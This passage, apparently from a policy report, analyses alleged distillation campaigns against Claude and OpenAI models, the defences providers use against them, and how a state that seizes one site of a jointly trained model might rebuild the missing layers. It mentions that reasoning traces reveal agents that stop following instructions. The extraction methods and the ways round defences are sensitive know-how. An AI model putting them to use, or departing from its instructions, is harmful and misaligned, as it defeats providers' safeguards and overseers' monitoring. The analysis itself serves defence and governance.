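| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
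| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges overlap with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

According to Anthropic, the laboratories used Claude's answers in different ways. Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and trained three generations of its Qwen models on it. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers and kept the answers for training. Zhipu used Claude to clean its training data and judge its models' outputs, and SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

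OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

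Almost all these figures come from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in its February post with high confidence, from request records and sometimes from information from other companies. But it did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check its counts.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the accusations that month. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.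 They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

The advisory contains at least one dating error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out, so they could have contributed only to later versions of V3. The error doesn't refute the general charge, but the advisory's lists of who copied which model need independent support.

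### How much the laboratories gained

Anthropic's reports contain a lot of information about what the laboratories took but very little about how much their models improved. Measuring the improvement would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the harvested answers and one without, which only the laboratories could do.

At least one analyst disagrees with the agencies that distillation is the core of these companies' work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February figures, judged that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model and was probably the work of a small team. It described Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader. The DeepSeek judgment may be out of date, since Anthropic's September count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February total.

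The volume of data suggests that the laboratories did most of the training themselves. Anthropic counts exchanges instead of tokens, but if the average answer had 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens. That is a fifth of the 1.4 trillion that the rule of thumb gives for a model the size of Llama 2 70B, and 1.5 per cent of the 20 trillion it gives for a model with a trillion weights. Even at Alibaba's peak rate, collecting 20 trillion tokens would take about nine years.

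The harvested answers could not have replaced pretraining on ordinary text for a large model. The laboratories seem to have used them in post-training, when a developer teaches a pretrained model to solve problems, write software and follow instructions. Post-training needs far less data, and good examples are expensive to produce, so a few billion well-chosen tokens may be more useful than one would expect from their number.

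Distillation also works best together with training that the student's developer must do itself. Javaheri and colleagues compared it on maths problems with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the successful ones. Reinforcement learning alone almost always produced a better model than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning was better than either. Distillation increased the range of problems the student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. The researchers tested the combination only on models of up to three billion weights, but leading developers commonly train models in this order.

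Anthropic's own experiments show that a student model can become very good at some tasks. According to a Chinese news report by 许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The report does not give the student's score before distillation, so the figures show how much full reasoning helped compared with summaries, but not the total gain. Anthropic also says in its September report that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested.

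Outsiders would have trouble measuring what a model gained from Claude, even if they could use the model. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did pass some requests to Claude, anyone testing their models through those services might sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests on published weights avoid this problem, but they still cannot distinguish that gain from what the model gained in other ways.

### Defences

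Many providers now return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and much recent defensive work aims to stop customers from obtaining the full version. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters, in *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The reduction therefore applies to reasoning, and distillers can still train on the ordinary answers that every customer receives.

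To defend against distillation, according to 许, Anthropic restricts who can use a model's stored reasoning, runs classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and imposes tighter limits and charges on accounts that keep trying. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. The company says that the classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, and that it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away.

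OpenAI described its measures on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an automated agent has stopped following its instructions. Partners who jointly run a model would face the same trade-off if they used its reasoning to monitor it.

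Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine defences that change what the provider sends back. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the same family, trained on answers to 10,000 prompts. These are the results for the strongest version of each type of change and for removing the reasoning:

| Defence | Maths problems solved | Programming problems solved | Conversation score (out of 10) |
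|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| paraphrase every answer freely | 69.4% | little change | little change |
| replace 30% of answers with wrong ones | little change | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| remove the reasoning | 31.4% | little change | little change |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that did serious damage, and only in maths. A computer program contains much of its own working, so a student can learn from it without any explanation. These results cast doubt on the agencies' recommendation that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Jiang's attacker did not filter out the wrong answers, and a more careful one would probably lose less. However, the student and teacher belonged to the same family, and defences may work better between unrelated models.

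Hiding the reasoning may also be less effective than it seems, because Javaheri and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning can largely make up for the missing reasoning. OpenAI's tests give more support for hiding it. Student models trained on exact reasoning still outperformed those trained on summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. The results may differ because OpenAI's students had only a little reinforcement learning, or because they worked on coding and computer security, while Javaheri and colleagues' students worked on maths.

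The protection also depends partly on what other developers do. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distil the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of the safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model. A state would not have that option if a project's model were far ahead of every other. But if rivals were close behind, a state could get much of the same benefit by distilling one of their models, however well the partners protected their own.

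### The grade of copy that queries have produced

None of these campaigns recovered any of the original weights, and the companies do not appear to have tried. They did not make functional copies either. According to the agencies, DeepSeek and Moonshot each used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a student trained on four developers' models will not closely match any one of them. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's newest model also suggests that it wanted whichever abilities were best at the time. Anthropic says the safeguards it trains into Claude do not carry over to a student, so a state could not rely on the student to predict what Claude would refuse.

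The campaigns have partly copied the deployed models' capabilities, most successfully in areas such as coding and tool use, where the student can learn from worked examples. The companies that ran them already had capable pretrained models, the computing power to continue training and staff who knew how to do it. A state with the same resources could follow this route without seizing anything, though it would need the deployed model's answers for as long as it kept improving its own model. Seized layers would add little because they would not be compatible with the student's internal vectors.

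## A worked case: one of four training sites is seized

Suppose four countries had trained Llama 2 70B together, with 20 of its 80 layers at each site. One host state has seized its site and holds those 20 layers, readable and in working order. It can also send prompts to the finished model, and it wants the other 60 layers or something that does the same job.

### Counting the unknowns

A state that holds site 2 lacks 51.9 billion weights. Every answer from the deployed model contains some information about them, so one can calculate the smallest number of answers that could determine them all. It depends on what the API returns for each token:

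| What the state receives per token | Most it can learn per token | Tokens needed to match the unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| the token itself | 15 bits | 55 billion |
| the token and its log-probability, to 16 bits | 31 bits | 27 billion |
| all 32,000 log-probabilities | 8,192 numbers | 6.3 million |
| the vector leaving every missing layer | 8,192 numbers per layer | about 104,000 |

The first two rows assume that the project stores each weight in 16 bits. The third row counts only 8,192 numbers, the hidden dimension, because the remaining logits add no information. The last row is so low because every token gives a separate set of numbers for each missing layer. A safety inspector might get such data, though ordinary customers don't.

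A state could feasibly collect any of these totals. At the peak rate of Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude, and with 2,000 tokens per answer, it would collect 55 billion tokens in nine days. The true minimum for text is higher, because the state learns something new from a token only if it could not have predicted that token. On ordinary text, a good language model has about three bits of uncertainty per token, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. At three bits per token, the state would need about 280 billion tokens, which would take a month and a half to collect at the same peak rate.

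But having as many numbers as unknowns does not mean that one can solve for them. A network of two ReLU neurons, *a*·max(0, *bx* + *c*) + *d*·max(0, *ex* + *f*), has six unknowns, but six answers may not be enough to find them. If the second neuron is off for all six inputs, the answers contain no information about *d*, *e* or *f*. Hasan and Vassilev calculated that five sets of curvature measurements would match the number of unknowns in the small feed-forward network they attacked. They point out that this does not show that five are enough, and they used 16.

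Attackers in the published experiments mostly received far more than the minimum, and some of them still failed:

| Attack | Unknown weights | Numbers received per unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, last layer of a text classifier | 769 | 1 | same labels as the original |
| Huang and colleagues, first two layers of Llama 2 70B, from those layers' outputs | 1.7 billion | up to 125 | no better than guessing |
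| Wang and colleagues, 16% of Llama-3-8B, from output probabilities | 1.31 billion | roughly 110 | perplexity 257, against 12.7 |
| Sakamoto and colleagues, feed-forward networks of Qwen3-0.6B | 263 million | about 10,000 | a working model |
| Liu and colleagues, ReLU network of eight small layers | 25,000 | at least 37,000 | 99.90% of effective weights |

The classifier attack succeeded at the minimum because its equations were linear. In a deep network, the unknown weights multiply one another and pass through non-linear steps. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing inputs that isolated single neurons, which a customer of a language model cannot do. The state's remaining option is to train the missing weights. At the ten tokens per missing weight that Sakamoto and colleagues used, it would need about 520 billion tokens, each with 1,000 log-probabilities.

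### What each site is worth

The state would have to train the missing layers whichever site it seized. The seized layers could reduce the compute needed for each training step, or the number of steps.

The first saving is small. Training on a token takes three roughly equal amounts of arithmetic: running the model, passing the correction signal back down through the layers, and calculating the change to each weight. The state can skip the last part for its genuine layers. If it seized site 1, it can also skip the second part for them, because nothing below layer 21 needs correcting. By this count, the state saves 17 per cent of the arithmetic per token if it seized site 1 and 8 per cent if it seized any other site. The second saving could be much larger, but nobody has measured it for a large language model.

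If the state seizes site 1, it has the token table and layers 1 to 20, so it can calculate the exact vectors entering layer 21 for any text. In the nearest published case, from Huang and colleagues, an attacker held the first six layers of the same model and did no better than guessing after a very small amount of training.

- An exact copy is out of reach, because the state sees only the combined effect of the 60 layers above its own.
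- A functional copy is possible in principle. The state could train new upper layers on real text with the deployed model as teacher, but the amount of training would be closer to pretraining than to fine-tuning. The best reason to expect a saving is that the image networks of Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer examples when the attacker kept genuine early layers. Site 1 may also have stored the project's training text.
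- For a capability copy, the state could ignore the fragment and train the best open-weight model on the deployed model's answers. It would then start from a working model instead of 60 random layers. The fragment would be worth using only if the project's model were far ahead of every open one.

**Sites 2 and 3** are probably the worst sites to seize. Huang and colleagues' attacker could not restore Llama 2 70B when only its first two layers were missing, and a state that seized site 2 would lack those two and 58 others.

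- An exact copy looks no more likely than at site 1. A middle site might seem a good place to try the method of Hasan and Vassilev, but the attacker must see what a single feed-forward network returns, and in a pipeline site 3 sends its results on to site 4, not back to site 2. Each network also receives its vectors through a normalisation step, which adds curvature of its own that the attacker would have to separate out.
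- For a functional copy, the state would have to train new layers on both sides of its fragment at once, with no working path from text to logits to begin with.
- For a capability copy, the state would probably leave the fragment unused, since it lacks the first and last layers, which matter most in pruned models.

**Site 4.** The state holds the final projection layer, so recovering that layer through the API would gain it nothing.

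- An exact copy remains out of reach, since 60 unknown layers lie between the prompt and the first layer the state knows.
- A functional copy depends on the API. Complete log-probabilities would give the state internal vectors to train towards, and text alone would not. Either way it has only one gap to fill, where a state at site 2 has two.
- For a capability copy, distillation into an open-weight model again looks better than building 60 layers underneath the seized ones.

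### Three sites held and one missing

With three sites, the state lacks about 17 billion weights. The minimum needed to recover them falls to 18 billion tokens of text, or 2.1 million tokens with full log-probabilities. More importantly, the state may now have both the input and output ends of the model.

If site 2 or site 3 is missing, the state can connect the layers on either side of the gap directly. Both blocks use the same coordinates, so some signal should get through. The result is a pruned model like those NVIDIA makes. Sreenivas and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B to half its layers and retrained it, and it lost fewer than seven points on MMLU. The state would be missing only a quarter of the layers, so a capability copy somewhat weaker than the original looks likely.

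The main doubt is about the teacher's outputs. NVIDIA's students learned from full logits, and a state that could see only text would train its student more slowly and probably get a worse result. To build a functional copy, it would also have to train 20 new layers in the gap, which nobody has tried.

If site 4 is missing, the experiments on Llama 2 are less encouraging for attackers than their main results suggest. Attackers did well when they lacked only the last layer, but site 4 holds the last eight layers of a 32-layer model. Hiding just the first of those eight did much more damage than hiding the last, especially in Mistral 7B. Missing all eight would presumably be worse, at least with so little training.

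Site 1 is the hardest to do without. The state would have no token table and would have to learn 17.4 billion weights, and any errors in them would pass through 60 genuine layers before reaching the output. The published attackers failed with a tenth as much missing, though they had a tiny training budget.

So a pipeline split has no clean threshold like the one in secret sharing. Three hosts that include both ends of the pipeline could probably build a usable model, but three hosts without site 1 might struggle.

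### A fragment from an unfinished model

A state that seized a site during training would hold older weights than those in the deployed model. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far weights move, using the public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers released snapshots throughout training. The table gives the distance between earlier checkpoints and the last one of the main pretraining stage, as a percentage of the overall size (norm) of the weights:

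| Steps still to go | Share of main pretraining still to go | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,814 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 30,814 | 2% | 10% |
| 100,814 | 7% | 16% |
| 400,814 | 28% | 36% |
| 700,814 | 50% | 60% |
| 1,000,814 | 71% | 92% |

Two unrelated sets of weights of equal norm would differ by about 141 per cent. The table's figures cover the whole model, including the token embeddings, which sites 2 and 3 do not hold. The embeddings account for 43 per cent of the squared distance in the last row, so the layers at those two sites may have changed less than the table suggests.

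Olmo's weights kept changing after main pretraining. Its developers ran a further pretraining stage, and the finished base model differed from the last main checkpoint by more than a third of its norm. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, moved the weights by another 15 to 16 per cent. Preference training (DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning moved them by only about 0.1 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-weight model. The attention and feed-forward weights moved by about 0.1 per cent, and no single weight moved by more than a hundredth of its matrix's standard deviation.

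Researchers disagree about how many weights reinforcement learning changes at all. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of weights were unchanged, spread evenly over the layers. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98 per cent of weights changed in every post-trained version of Qwen3-14B, including the one trained by reinforcement learning.

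The disagreement comes partly from what researchers count as a change, since Mukherjee and colleagues ignored changes of up to 0.00001. Rounding also matters. When Shiromani repeated the preference training of a one-billion-weight model in higher precision and then rounded the result to 16 bits, 48 per cent of the weights were identical to their starting values, just as in the released version. A state that wants an exact copy needs the rounded values, because the deployed model probably uses them too. A fragment from just before reinforcement learning might already match most of the corresponding final weights bit for bit.

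A small change to a model's weights can still alter its behaviour a great deal. Shiromani compared each training update with random changes of the same size, measuring how far each shifted the model's next-token probabilities. Preference training shifted them about 400 to 23,000 times as much as a random change, and reinforcement learning about 400 to 1,500 times. Long stretches of pretraining shifted them no more than a random change on ordinary prose, but up to 25 times as much on maths and code. An old fragment would therefore probably handicap the state more in maths and programming than in fluent prose.

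The evidence is mixed on whether old layers would work beside newer ones. Shiromani blended two checkpoints of a small Pythia model. The predictions of a blend 30 per cent of the way from the first checkpoint to the second had a divergence of 2.66 from the first checkpoint's, compared with 0.40 for the second checkpoint's. Both checkpoints worked, but the mixture was worse than either. However, Shiromani blended every weight, which is not the same as swapping whole layers.

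Swapping whole layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model does little harm to its general knowledge. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo2-13B in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The last layers changed most in training, about twice as much as the early ones. So a fragment from site 4 would go out of date fastest during supervised fine-tuning, and one from site 1 or site 2 slowest.

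Specific learned behaviour is more fragile. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well hybrids of base and fine-tuned OLMo 2 judged statements. The base model scored 0.63 and the fine-tuned model 3.20. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model kept the improvement (3.76), but one with the first 16 lost it (0.38). *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) suggests that changes to the late layers may also work only with the earlier layers of the same checkpoint.

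The seized fragment would contain some of the results of pretraining, which are expensive to reproduce. The state could use the deployed model's answers to copy the behaviour added by post-training, which takes far less data, but only if it had the other three-quarters of the pretrained model.

### Access after the seizure

The seizure might end the state's query access. If the four sites also served the finished model, taking site 2 would interrupt the pipeline and the state would lose its teacher. The partners could restart the service only if they had kept a spare copy of layers 21 to 40. Without one, neither side could run the model, because the state would hold the only copy of those layers and the partners the only copies of the rest.

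If the partners could still run the model, they would probably close the state's accounts at once, but the state would keep the answers it had already collected. A government that planned the seizure could gather data for weeks beforehand, and the counting above suggests the volume is manageable for text. Limits on how much any partner can query before a dispute may therefore matter as much as the ability to cut off its access afterwards.

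A state whose own accounts are cut off could still get the model's outputs indirectly. Companies in other countries resell access or build the model into their products, and the alleged distillation campaigns also relied on fraudulent accounts and purchased records of conversations. Log-probabilities would be harder to get this way than text, because most products display only the finished answer.

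The partners could also replace the deployed model. Another round of reinforcement learning would change its answers but move the weights by only about 0.1 per cent, so the seized fragment would still closely match. To make the fragment obsolete, they would have to resume pretraining for a long time or train a new model from scratch.

Access that the state holds by right is harder to withdraw. A host state might receive guaranteed use of the model in return for land and electricity, or its safety agency might have the right to test the model. Ordinary use gives the state no more than other customers get. Safety testing can give it more, because inspectors may ask to fine-tune the model or read its internal activations. With the vectors leaving each layer, the state could train each of the 60 missing layers separately instead of all together, and the minimum would fall to the last row of the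 counting table. The failed attack on two hidden layers suggests that this would still not guarantee success.

The partners could reduce this risk without refusing inspections. Inspectors could run their tests on the partners' machines and take away the results instead of the raw vectors. The agreement could also automatically suspend the privileged access of any host that interfered with a site. Neither measure helps if the state has already stored vectors that passed through its own site.

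### What each safeguard removes

The safeguards protect against different parts of the attack:

| Safeguard | What the state loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| protected chips and encrypted storage | the fragment, if the protection holds | answers from the deployed model |
| an API that returns only text | final-layer recovery and site 4's view of internal vectors | distillation from text |
| random transforms between sites | the use of layers taken from other sites at other times | its own 20 layers |
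| both ends of the model at one trusted site | the token table, the first and last layers, and the training text | middle layers |
| final training stages elsewhere | the final version of its layers | an older version |

Protected hardware is the only one of these measures that could keep the fragment from the state altogether. Huang and colleagues call the overhead of running a whole large model inside an enclave prohibitive. Recent AI chips have encrypted modes with much less overhead, but those modes usually face weaker attackers than a government with a laboratory and unlimited physical access. Encrypting the weights only in storage does not help if the state takes over the site while the machines are running.

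The partners lose little by withholding log-probabilities. They would also have to withhold logit bias, since one attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* works with logit bias alone. As a compromise for services that want to keep returning logits, *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes passing the model's outputs through a learned matrix, which removes much of what a student model could learn from them while keeping the answers accurate. A state at site 4 would then calculate the wrong internal vectors, unless it could work out the matrix.

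An attacker can still transfer capability to a student model by training it on the deployed model's text, even where the provider returns only summaries of the model's reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues had another model expand such summaries into full reasoning. The expanded version only has to be useful enough for the student to learn from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't have to match the hidden original.

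The transforms of Long and colleagues do nothing against a single seizure. They help only if the state later obtains layers from other sites. In the test, an attacker with a complete but mismatched set of layers still had to do about 60 per cent of the original training. The transforms also make the weights harder to inspect, so a project that relies on mutual inspection would have to weigh this protection against the trust that inspection provides.

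The easiest safeguard may be to choose carefully which site holds which layers. One trusted site could hold layers 1 to 10 and 71 to 80, along with the token table, the final projection layer and the training text, while the other three divide the middle layers. Vectors would have to return to the trusted site for the final layers, which adds one link to the pipeline. The experiments on hidden early layers and on pruning both suggest that the other sites would then hold the least useful parts of the model. However, middle layers change little in fine-tuning, so stolen copies of them would also stay up to date longest.

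The political difficulty is that Forethought's split is meant to restrain the United States, which would also be the obvious trusted host for both ends. The partners would be giving the most useful fragment to the member they most wanted to restrain. Finishing the training elsewhere makes this problem worse, because whoever runs the last stages alone needs all the weights.
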